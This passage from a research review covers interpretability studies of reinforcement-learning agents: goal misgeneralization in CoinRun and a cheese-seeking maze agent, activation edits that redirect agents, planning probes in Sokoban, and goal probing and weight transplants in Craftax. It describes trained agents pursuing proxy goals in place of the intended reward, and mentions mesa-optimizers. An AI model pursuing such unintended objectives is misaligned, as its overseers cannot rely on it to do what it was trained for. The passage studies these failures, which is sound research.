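| 3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three networks give the same value estimate on every ordinary level. Attribution would still distinguish them and predict what each does when the coin moves if contributions were additive, but in a deep network a feature's response to an object can depend on what is around that object. For example, a feature that responds to a coin only beside a wall is indistinguishable from a coin detector as long as every coin is beside a wall.

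Hilton and colleagues' observations suggest some dependence of this kind. Their coin feature also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen, which showed that the agent was moving right at full speed. In one episode, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. The network misidentified it as a coin, which raised the value from 95 to 98 percent for a single step.

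They tested some of their other interpretations by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature from the input to the next layer, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, and its losses to enemies barely changed. When they made the buzzsaws themselves invisible, the original agent lost 32 percent of levels to them, so the edited network must have had another way of detecting them. They report no such edit for coins. Such an edit might have shown little on ordinary levels, where an agent that runs to the end will reach the coin without seeing it.

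### The dispute over changed levels

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the coin experiments, applied the same tools to levels with the coin in a random place. The researchers first ran Hilton and colleagues' published agent on these levels. The agent ignored the coin and went to the end, as their own agents did. It was therefore not pursuing coins, even though its critic seemed to assign value to them on ordinary levels.

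On the changed levels, attribution generally no longer gave the coin positive value. The features had also changed. Several responded to images in which many coins were mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none detected coins regardless of context. jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive. They found it clearer to follow the value estimate through one episode, where it rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than at any point where the coin might have caused a rise.

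In a comment on the post, Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several objections to the analysis. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the changed levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks the squares that show the agent's speed, so the network was facing unfamiliar images for reasons unrelated to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the changed levels both to select the features and to calculate their shares. The original coin feature might still have had some positive value there, but too little for the method to select it. Hilton suggested selecting features on ordinary levels and then measuring their shares on changed ones.

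Hilton also noted that a feature's label comes from the images that activate it most strongly. A feature that gives coins only a small weight may still have coins in most of those images, so the apparent mixing could be partly due to how the features are displayed. If the coin's share did fall, the layers below might have responded less to the coin, or the layers above might have made less use of that response. The reanalysis could not distinguish these explanations.

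The objections weaken the claim that the coin feature broke up when the coin moved, but they are weaker against the later experiments with 950 images and the permeable wall. In those experiments, Langosco and colleagues used an agent trained on the Procgen version and read the critic's output directly, so they did not have to select features. They also computed attribution maps from how sensitive the value was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they caution that the coin might still matter somewhat and that the sign of an attribution is often hard to interpret.

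The positive share attributed to the coin may still correctly describe how the critic reached its estimate on ordinary levels. But it doesn't establish the agent's goal, because the actor does not use the critic's estimate to choose actions, and both an agent that runs to the end and an agent that seeks coins could have such a critic. A measurement taken under training conditions can distinguish the two goals only if the network already treats them differently there, and the researcher can check that only by moving the coin.

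In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) question whether a coin agent's later layers represent the coin at all. They reproduced the failure, then trained a second policy on the changed levels to decide at each step whether the coin agent or an expert should act. Given the raw image, this policy called the expert on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the activity of the coin agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, mostly near ledges.

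Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not capture the coin. This need not contradict Hilton and colleagues, who found their coin feature much earlier in a different network. Later layers may drop what an earlier one detects. The second policy might also have had information about the coin but failed to use it. Probing each layer for the coin's presence, with an untrained network as the baseline, would be a more direct test.

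If the conclusion is right, it limits what such an agent can signal about its own failure. The researchers let the coin agent ask for help whenever it was uncertain which action to take. It rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin, and asked most often at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced the preference for colour in the second maze to shrinking the image to the agent's resolution, which made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained over 1,000 agents.

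An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. If it uses the green grid, it will detect a yellow gem but barely detect a red line, so it will seem to prefer colour to shape.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained 100 agents on a yellow line against a black background, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly between them, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between those two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The choice of colour grid therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

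When choosing between a green line and the yellow gem, many agents went for the line, so the same training could produce an apparent preference for shape. A few agents behaved even more unusually. Of 512 that learned to find a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A finding about one trained network may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

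The newest extension measures preferences much more broadly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or one and then another in two stages. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and gave every object a score, such that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

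Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore largely consistent, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. Shape influenced these choices more than colour did, the reverse of the original maze result. Brown and Young used one seed per training history, so the doubt that Ramanauskas and Şimşek raised applies to their results on any single agent, but the pattern across many agents is harder to attribute to chance.

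Earlier goals also persisted. An agent that learned to reach one object and then another still favoured features of the first, even when the second lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young then tried to predict preferences from the training history alone. Their model gives each colour and shape a value, and simulates how training on one object raises the values of similar ones. After they fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture how earlier goals shape later ones.

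## Editing target signals in maze agents

Langosco and colleagues tested their maze agents by moving the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) instead changed the activations inside one of those agents.

The network has about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It receives an image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in four directions or staying put. It is one of 15 networks, each trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right $n \times n$ squares, with a different $n$ from 1 to 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with $n = 5$.

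The choice of $n$ affects which representations to expect inside the agent. With $n = 1$, going to the corner always earned the reward, and the agent never detoured for cheese. With $n = 5$, the agent still had to find the cheese once it got near the corner, so training rewarded it for locating the cheese. The coin agent, by contrast, could succeed without tracking the coin.

### When the agent goes for the cheese

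Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. In many of the others it went to the corner, and occasionally it went to neither.

A statistical model predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps between the cheese and the decision square, and the straight-line distance between the cheese and that square. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when each distance was shorter. The model's predictions were 82.4 percent accurate, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

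The third distance is surprising, because walls make straight-line distance irrelevant to how soon the agent can collect the reward. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers pursuit. But leaving this distance out lowered accuracy only to 81.7 percent, and it had the expected effect in nine of the 13 networks they compared, while the other two distances did in all 13.

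### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. About halfway through this network, a layer outputs 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations.

An earlier account of the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), describes how the researchers found the channels that follow the cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then examined the channels that changed. Channel 55 was positive at the cheese's position and negative elsewhere, and when they moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They inspected all 128 channels and found eleven that behaved like this. Setting channel 55 to zero slightly reduced the agent's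 tendency to seek cheese, and they noticed no other effect.

Mini and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the eleven channels affect behaviour through the cheese's position. They ran the agent in maze A but replaced the channels' values with those from maze B. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise the agent should act in maze A as if the cheese were at its maze B location.

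Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in different places and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place. The first figure would be below 100 percent even if the channels completely controlled the agent, because two cheese positions often call for the same first step. The second figure means that the channels also carry some other information about the maze.

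Another measure gave a weaker result. Across every square in 30 mazes, swapping the channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent when the cheese's position was random and 0.88 percent when it was the same. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The cheese's position therefore mattered only for the channels the researchers had selected, but those channels had a larger effect than the random ones even when the position was the same. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have selected channels with a large influence on actions in general. They also note that many trivial changes and a few important ones could produce the same average.

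### Moving the target with one number

If the agent follows the peak in channel 55, moving that peak should change where the agent goes. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to 5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. If the shortest path to a square takes $t$ steps, and the agent takes the correct action $a_i$ at step $i$ with probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, the score is

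$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The measure is the agent's typical probability of taking the correct step, so it does not automatically fall for longer paths. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all squares. Editing all eleven channels, by setting one activation in each to 1.0, gave 0.695.

These scores don't measure how often the agent reaches the target. An agent with a 0.647 probability of taking the correct step each time would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3 percent of the time. At a probability of 0.695, it would do so 2.6 percent of the time. In either case, it might still reach the target after a detour.

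Mini and colleagues compared the edited agent with two baselines. The unedited agent scored lower, and an agent with real cheese on the target square scored higher. The network must therefore also track the cheese in some way that the eleven channels do not capture.

The edits worked best near the path from the agent's starting point, at the bottom left, to the top-right corner. With seven of the channels edited, the score was about 0.9 for squares on that path and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The edit raised the score above the unedited agent's at every distance. One of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes they could send the agent to the top left about 50 percent of the time and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time, but had not measured either rate.

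The average score also fell as mazes got larger, whichever channels the researchers edited. The earlier account, based on a few examples, gave the opposite impression. Larger mazes have more squares far from the path to the corner, which could explain at least part of the fall.

### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a motive?

In the earlier account, the researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why they hadn't called it the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is what should change when the cheese moves. One of the researchers replied that a motivation to seek cheese is simply whatever part of the network draws the agent to a place that tracks the cheese, so changing where the agent thinks the cheese is also changes the motivation. The researcher added that different channels seem to encourage pursuit under slightly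 different conditions. For instance, an edit to channel 42 affected the agent only in some parts of the maze, unlike edits to channels 55 and 88.

This dispute is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. The reader argued that editing beliefs would not reliably control a more capable agent, because the effect of a false belief depends on the agent's plans.

The two readings also predict different results. Several of the relevant experiments used a "cheese vector", which is the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus its activations in the same maze without it. If two activations are 1 and 3 with cheese and 0 and 2 without it, the vector is (1, 1). The researchers calculated the vector with the agent at its starting square, then added it to or subtracted it from all 32,768 activations wherever the agent went in the maze.

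| Experiment | Prediction if the activity holds the cheese's position | Prediction if it holds a motive to reach cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the peak far from the corner | Agent may ignore it, as it may ignore real cheese there | Agent goes there | Agent often went to the corner instead |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Agent acts as if there were no cheese | Agent stops seeking cheese | Usually the same as hiding the cheese |
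| Add the cheese vector | Little change, since the cheese is already visible | Agent seeks cheese more | No effect |
| Subtract one maze's vector in another maze | Works only if the cheese is in about the same place | Works wherever the cheese is | Worked only within about two squares |

The second experiment cannot distinguish between the readings, because an agent that cannot detect the cheese behaves the same way as one with no motive to reach it. The other three experiments favour the position reading. The last provides the most direct evidence, since a general motive to reach cheese should not depend on where the cheese was when the researchers measured it.

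A defender of the motive reading could say that the network has a separate motive for each place, or that the motive was already at full strength before the researchers added the vector. The pattern also has exceptions. In a few mazes, subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as hiding the cheese, and in the network trained with $n = 6$, adding the vector increased pursuit in one maze.

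By this report's definitions, the eleven channels carry a target signal. Editing them makes the agent act as if the cheese were somewhere else, but Mini and colleagues did not use them to make the agent pursue a different kind of thing. They call the channels "goal representations", which is a broader term.

This maze cannot fully settle whether channel 55 represents the cheese's position or the goal of reaching it, because the agent only uses the position to go there. A better test would be to train a network on mazes where a coloured border signals whether to reach the cheese or avoid it. If channel 55 responded to the cheese equally in both conditions, it would represent the position, and the goal would have to be represented in activity that changed with the border. If it responded only when the agent should approach the cheese, that would be much stronger evidence that it represents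 the goal. Researchers could then edit the activity that differed between the conditions and see whether the agent competently approached cheese it should avoid.

Another reader of the earlier account proposed repeating the subtraction at successive layers. Subtracting the cheese from the input image would hide it, and the same should be true at later layers as long as the network is still interpreting the image. The layer where the edit stops working would then show where the network starts choosing its moves. The researchers tried other layers, and one recalled that only the original layer gave good results. However, an edit can also fail because the information at that layer is encoded in a form that depends on the agent's position.

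### The pull of the corner

The edits to the eleven channels provide evidence only about the agent's pursuit of cheese. When the edits fail, the agent still tends to go to the corner, but they don't show what produces this tendency.

In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner looked for an edit that would affect the agent's tendency to head for the top-right corner. He compared the network's activity in an ordinary maze and in the same maze after opening a path that reached further into that corner. Adding the difference, which he called the top-right vector, made the agent more likely to head for the corner. Mini and colleagues confirmed the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, and it also worked when combined with subtracting the cheese vector.

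Subtracting the top-right vector, however, did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner. A reader of Turner's post suggested that the vector contains information about a path to the corner. Adding it would make the agent perceive such a path, while subtracting it would do nothing if the network had not already represented one. On this account, the apparent path attracts the agent only because the agent already tends toward the corner, so the vector's effect depends on this tendency but does not reveal where the network encodes it. Another reader sketched how a single fixed preference could produce all the behaviour if the agent scored each outcome by how far up and to the right it ends, plus a bonus for cheese. Changing what the agent perceives would then change where it goes without changing its preferences.

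Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also examined the corner tendency. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability above 80 percent. In another, where the route to the corner began by going left, it moved left with 96 percent probability, so it was not just following a habit of moving up. They wondered whether the agent treats the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. But when they placed it in the corner with the cheese elsewhere, it had less than a 10 percent chance of moving toward the cheese. These examples illustrate the tendency but do little to explain it, because the researchers chose individual mazes, reported no rates over many mazes, and did not edit the network.

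*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the action. It compares mazes that differ by one wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 was strongly active when the path led up, and channel 73 when it led right.

The study then selected decision squares in 25-by-25 mazes where channel 121 was strongly active. When the cheese was in its training region, the way to the cheese led up in 99.5 percent of cases, and the agent almost always went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95 percent of cases, but up was the way to the cheese in only 39 percent and the way to the corner in the other 61 percent.

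In mazes like those in training, channel 121 indicates almost perfectly whether the cheese lies upward, so a researcher who tested only those mazes would conclude that this is what it represents. That description fails when the cheese is moved, although later layers respond to the channel in much the same way. The difference between the two sets of mazes is probably somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares in the training-like mazes were closer to both the cheese and the corner, and the study did not correct for this.

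In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent found it 52 percent of the time with channel 121 set to zero and 40 percent without the edit. Suppressing any upward push could produce this improvement, because the channel pushes the agent upward and the agent seldom needs to go up in these mazes. The result therefore does not show that the edit removed a goal of reaching the top-right corner. When the cheese is at the top left and the agent has to climb to reach it, the edit should help if it specifically weakened the pull of the top-right corner, but do harm if it only suppressed upward moves.

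The study speculates that the agent may have learned to head for the corner early in training, then gradually learned to look for cheese. Under this hypothesis, training stopped rewarding further change once the agent always found the cheese in the training region, so some of the earlier tendency remained. Testing the channel at different points in training would show whether it pointed to the corner first.

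### Choosing among keys in Heist

The maze contains only one object worth reaching, so it cannot be used to study how a network selects among several. Other researchers therefore studied an agent trained on Heist, another Procgen game. In Heist, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Their network had five convolutional layers instead of 15 and mastered the game after about 800 million training steps.

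In a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, the agent still went for the blue key first in 93 percent of trials, even though the keys served no purpose there. It had evidently learned the usual order of collection as well as, or instead of, the reason for that order.

The researchers found no separate channels for different objects. When they placed each object in turn at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded in nearly the same pattern over time, but at different strengths. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity through a larger set of units, few of them active at once. If the network had combined several object detectors in each channel, this might have separated them, but single units still responded to several objects at different strengths.

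The researchers then added the same number to every activation in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent collect the green key first in 94 percent of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it collect the red key first in 52 percent. The agent could still navigate, though it more often collected nothing when the shifts were extreme. Vectors like those from the cheese maze were much less effective.

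The researchers' explanation suggests that adding a constant changes the network's representation of the task state, so the agent follows its usual order from the wrong starting point. During ordinary play, activity in some channels is strongly negative in regions the agent still has to visit and rises toward zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. Adding a constant therefore makes the activity resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next. The result still looks more like a change of goal than anything in the cheese maze, because the agent competently went to a different object.

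The red key does not fit this explanation, because subtracting a constant should make the game look less advanced, yet it sent the agent to the red key, the last in the sequence. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 increased how often the agent took the red key first, to 75 percent of trials. The researchers could not predict which shift would lead to which object. The gem was the hardest object to select, and attempts succeeded 50 percent of the time in the first layer, 12 percent in the second and 3 percent in the last convolutional layer.

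In a more controlled edit, the researchers set the activity to zero in the regions corresponding to three of the four arms, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed regions, whatever they contained. Zeroing just 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Like channel 55, these channels carry a target signal, but theirs marks places worth visiting regardless of which object is there.

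Linear probes on the third convolutional layer predicted the next object in the sequence with 99.3 percent accuracy. The order never changed in training, so the keys still on the screen always determine the next object. The probes may have decoded the stage of the game, so their accuracy is not evidence of a separate goal signal. To distinguish the two, researchers could train an agent with a cue that sets a different order in each level, then look for activity that changes with the cue while the visible keys stay the same.

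Most edits to a single location in Heist worked only at values beyond 99.9 percent of those the network normally produces, so they may act through a route the network does not use in ordinary play. Setting regions to zero avoids this problem, since zero is within the normal range. Most of the results came from one saved version of one network, and the roles of particular channels drifted as training continued. A search for goal directions in agents that play the survival game Craftax failed, so it is also unclear how far such methods extend to richer games.

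## Probing for plans and goals in Sokoban and Craftax agents

The probes in Heist may have decoded only which keys were still on the screen. Fitting the same probes to the raw screen would test for this. Researchers have made this comparison for agents in two other games. Probes on the network were far more accurate than probes on the raw input in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but no better in Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft.

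### A planner without a model of the game

A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, four boxes and four targets, and the player has to push every box onto a target. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an actor-critic agent of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no search procedure. Its recurrent network has three layers, each with 32 channels of 8 by 8 activations, so every square of the board has its own place in every channel. Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through its three layers. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3 percent of new levels.

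Agents of this type behave as if they plan. They solve more of the difficult levels when researchers make them stand still for the first few steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their agent had learned to gain this time on its own by pacing in circles at the start of a level. But learned habits could also produce such behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network.

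The researchers expected the network to store a plan square by square, so they trained linear probes to predict two things about each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The researchers took the correct values from what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

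For box pushes, "never" is correct on about nine squares in ten, so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true "left" squares that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the average of this score over the five answers. The network's figures are for its last layer.

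| The probe reads | Agent's path, from the network | Agent's path, from the raw board | Box pushes, from the network | Box pushes, from the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| A 3 by 3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Widening the probes' view helped the raw-board probe much more than the network probe, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. The study's main baseline was the raw board rather than an untrained network. But the researchers also probed the agent every million steps during early training and found that most of the improvement came early.

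The hypothesis that the network stored its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right, also failed the same test. Probes that read a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes. A researcher who tried only these probes might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

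The plan also improved while the agent stood still. Over five such steps (15 ticks), the probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour became steadily more accurate. The board did not change, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. If $w_k$ is the direction that the probe uses to recognise answer $k$, and $g_{x,y}$ is the network's activity at square $(x,y)$, the edit is

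$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for a move or push to its activations at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels of each kind and repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

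| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between directions. The agent has only two routes available, so almost any disturbance of the short one may send it down the other.

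In a further experiment, editing the plan improved the agent's performance, which is harder to explain as disturbance. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. Without extra time to compute before acting, the agent made this mistake in all 200 levels. When the researchers edited the plan so that the agent would enter the corridor, or would push the first box out of the way, it solved levels that it otherwise failed. However, editing the box's path in the second layer did no better than editing with a random direction.

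None of these edits changed the agent's goal. The agent still pushed the boxes to the targets, either by a different route or after a better first move. Sokoban has only one goal, so there was no other goal to switch the agent to.

### How routes grow and die

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, worked out much of how the plan forms. They examined the network from the 2024 study, which has the same design and was trained for 2 billion steps. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled them by hand instead of fitting probes. They called 59 of them path channels. Of these, 20 mark squares from which the agent will push a box in a particular direction, 10 do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. Another 21 channels have no clear label.

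Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, up to about 50 moves ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the plan for the second push until the agent has made the first, and the plan then moves to a short-term channel.

To find out which channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers reset groups of channels, replacing their stored activity with what the network would compute from the previous image alone. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while resetting the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Resetting a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels reset does not fully explain the difference.

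The connections between these channels show how a route grows. Each kernel is a small grid of weights that a layer applies at every square. Some kernels extend a route forward from a box by copying a "down" mark to the square below, and others extend a route backward from a target by copying the mark to the square above. The kernels that add turns are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

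A small board, simplified from one of the paper's examples, shows the process. Columns A to C run from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from top to bottom. The box is at A1 and the target is at C3. The agent can walk freely around them, so it can push the box down and then right, or right and then down.

| Stage | Squares marked "down" | Squares marked "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First marks, near the box and the target | A1, C2 | A1, B3 |
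| After the marks spread by one square | A1, A2, C1, C2 | A1, B1, A3, B3 |
| After the two directions compete at the box | A1, A2 | A3, B3 |

The first marks come straight from the image. A1 gets both marks because the box could start either way, and C2 and B3 are marked because one more push from either square would reach the target. One round of spreading completes both routes. The box can leave A1 in only one direction, and another set of kernels selects it by making each direction strengthen itself and suppress the others. In the trained network, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. The route that starts with "right" then fades, and the agent pushes the box down twice and then right twice. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

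If a wall is added at A3, the "down" marks at A1 and A2 lead into it. Walls contribute negative values to the path channels, and the kernels that extend a route also carry these values back along it, so the mark at A2 weakens first and then the one at A1. "Right" then becomes stronger than "down" at the box, and the plan goes along the top and down the other side.

The researchers observed this kind of backtracking on a 20 by 20 level, where a route growing back from the target ran past a junction and hit a wall. Negative values travelled back to the junction, and the route took the other branch. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned its route through the wall instead. They then tried the same edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned square suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a negative value. The edit prevented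 the loss 85.1 percent of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9 percent in short-term ones, where negative values are also used in the competition between directions.

Understanding the mechanism also let them repair a failure. Marks fade as they spread, so a network trained on small boards cannot complete very long routes. On one family of zigzag levels, it failed on every board larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve boards of up to 25 by 25.

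Automated searches of four more networks, trained from different random seeds, found similar channels and kernels. The account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an apparently irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan. The network's design also suits Sokoban unusually well, since the network has one position for every square and a box can only move to a neighbouring square.

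### Two kinds of value

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of the path marks to a value function, because it determines which route the network keeps and passes information that a route is bad back to the start of that route. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call it "sort of a value function". The qualification is fair, because the marks rank routes but do not predict the reward each route would earn.

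Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so shorter solutions earned more. To see whether the marks reflect this, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Taking the longer route would reduce the reward by at least 0.6 more. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one, whose marks reached the target more strongly. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore appears to favour whichever route connects first. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter route, because every route grows at the same speed.

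The critic's value estimate is a separate output. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels to estimate how many steps remain and how much reward the agent will lose by taking them. If so, the value estimate depends on the plan's length, even though the process that picks the plan ignores length. A researcher who had only the critic's output would wrongly infer that the agent compares routes by length, much as the coin agent's critic was misleading about its actor.

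Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The evidence for search is strong. The objective is harder to locate, because the paper identifies no channel that separately stores "boxes belong on targets". It is most likely in the weights that start routes at targets and stop them there. One could test this by editing those weights so that routes start at some other object. If the agent then found its way around obstacles to push boxes to that object, the weights would be a goal representation.

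### Looking for goals in Craftax

In Craftax, the player explores a two-dimensional world, gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. *Searching for Goals*, a 2025 project write-up, examines whether an agent trained on this game represents its current goal, and whether changing that representation would redirect the agent.

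The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps without an explicit model of the game. It worked from a store of past observations, each a list of symbols rather than an image.

The researcher trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next visible square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation. A player's surroundings and inventory often make the sensible next step obvious. For example, if the agent is standing at a crafting table with enough wood, it's easy to guess that it will make a pickaxe next, whether or not the network represents that goal.

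The researcher also added the probes' directions to the network's activity, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban, but the agent did not pursue other goals. This fits the baseline result, because a probe that succeeds by detecting wood in the inventory has learned a direction for wood, and strengthening that direction need not change the agent's goal.

*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent's activity contains no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, and that the agent does not appear to represent goals explicitly. Equal accuracy between probes on the activity and probes on the observation is too weak to establish this. For example, if the observation determines the next achievement 90 percent of the time, and the agent is otherwise equally likely to pursue either of two, the best probe on the observation would be 95 percent accurate. A perfect reading of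 the agent's goal would be 100 percent accurate, so a probe that read the goal imperfectly might show almost no advantage. Testing only the ambiguous moments would widen the gap between the best observation probe and a perfect reading to 50 versus 100 percent.

### Transplanting weights

A second approach did redirect the agent. The researcher trained copies of it for another 50 million steps, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches, gathering iron or placing stone on water. A penalty on changes kept each copy close to the original. The researcher then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent.

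Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the network, were enough for the original agent to match the fully retrained copy on the new objective. Some objectives required several steps. To place stone on water, for instance, the agent has to collect stone and find water.

Training on the same reward with five different environment seeds changed many of the same weights, whereas five random selections of weights would have almost none in common. The sets of weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, as one would expect of two tasks that need similar skills. When the researcher transplanted the sets for two objectives together, the agent mostly pursued both.

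These edits come closer to changing a goal than the route edits in Sokoban did, because the agent competently pursued a different outcome. But the transplanted weights came from new training, so the result shows that a small change is enough to redirect the agent, but not that the original agent stored its goals in the weights that were replaced. The number of changed weights is also small partly because training penalized the absolute size of changes, which tends to concentrate them in few weights.

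### Reflexes, or goals the probes missed

The write-up interprets the results as evidence of goal-specific reflexes. On this reading, the agent has separate sets of learned responses for goals such as cows and coal, rather than a general slot that could hold any goal and direct a common planning process toward it. The transplant would then strengthen one of these sets. The write-up acknowledges that the weight results are inconclusive and suggests that some weights may instead evaluate actions with respect to particular goals.

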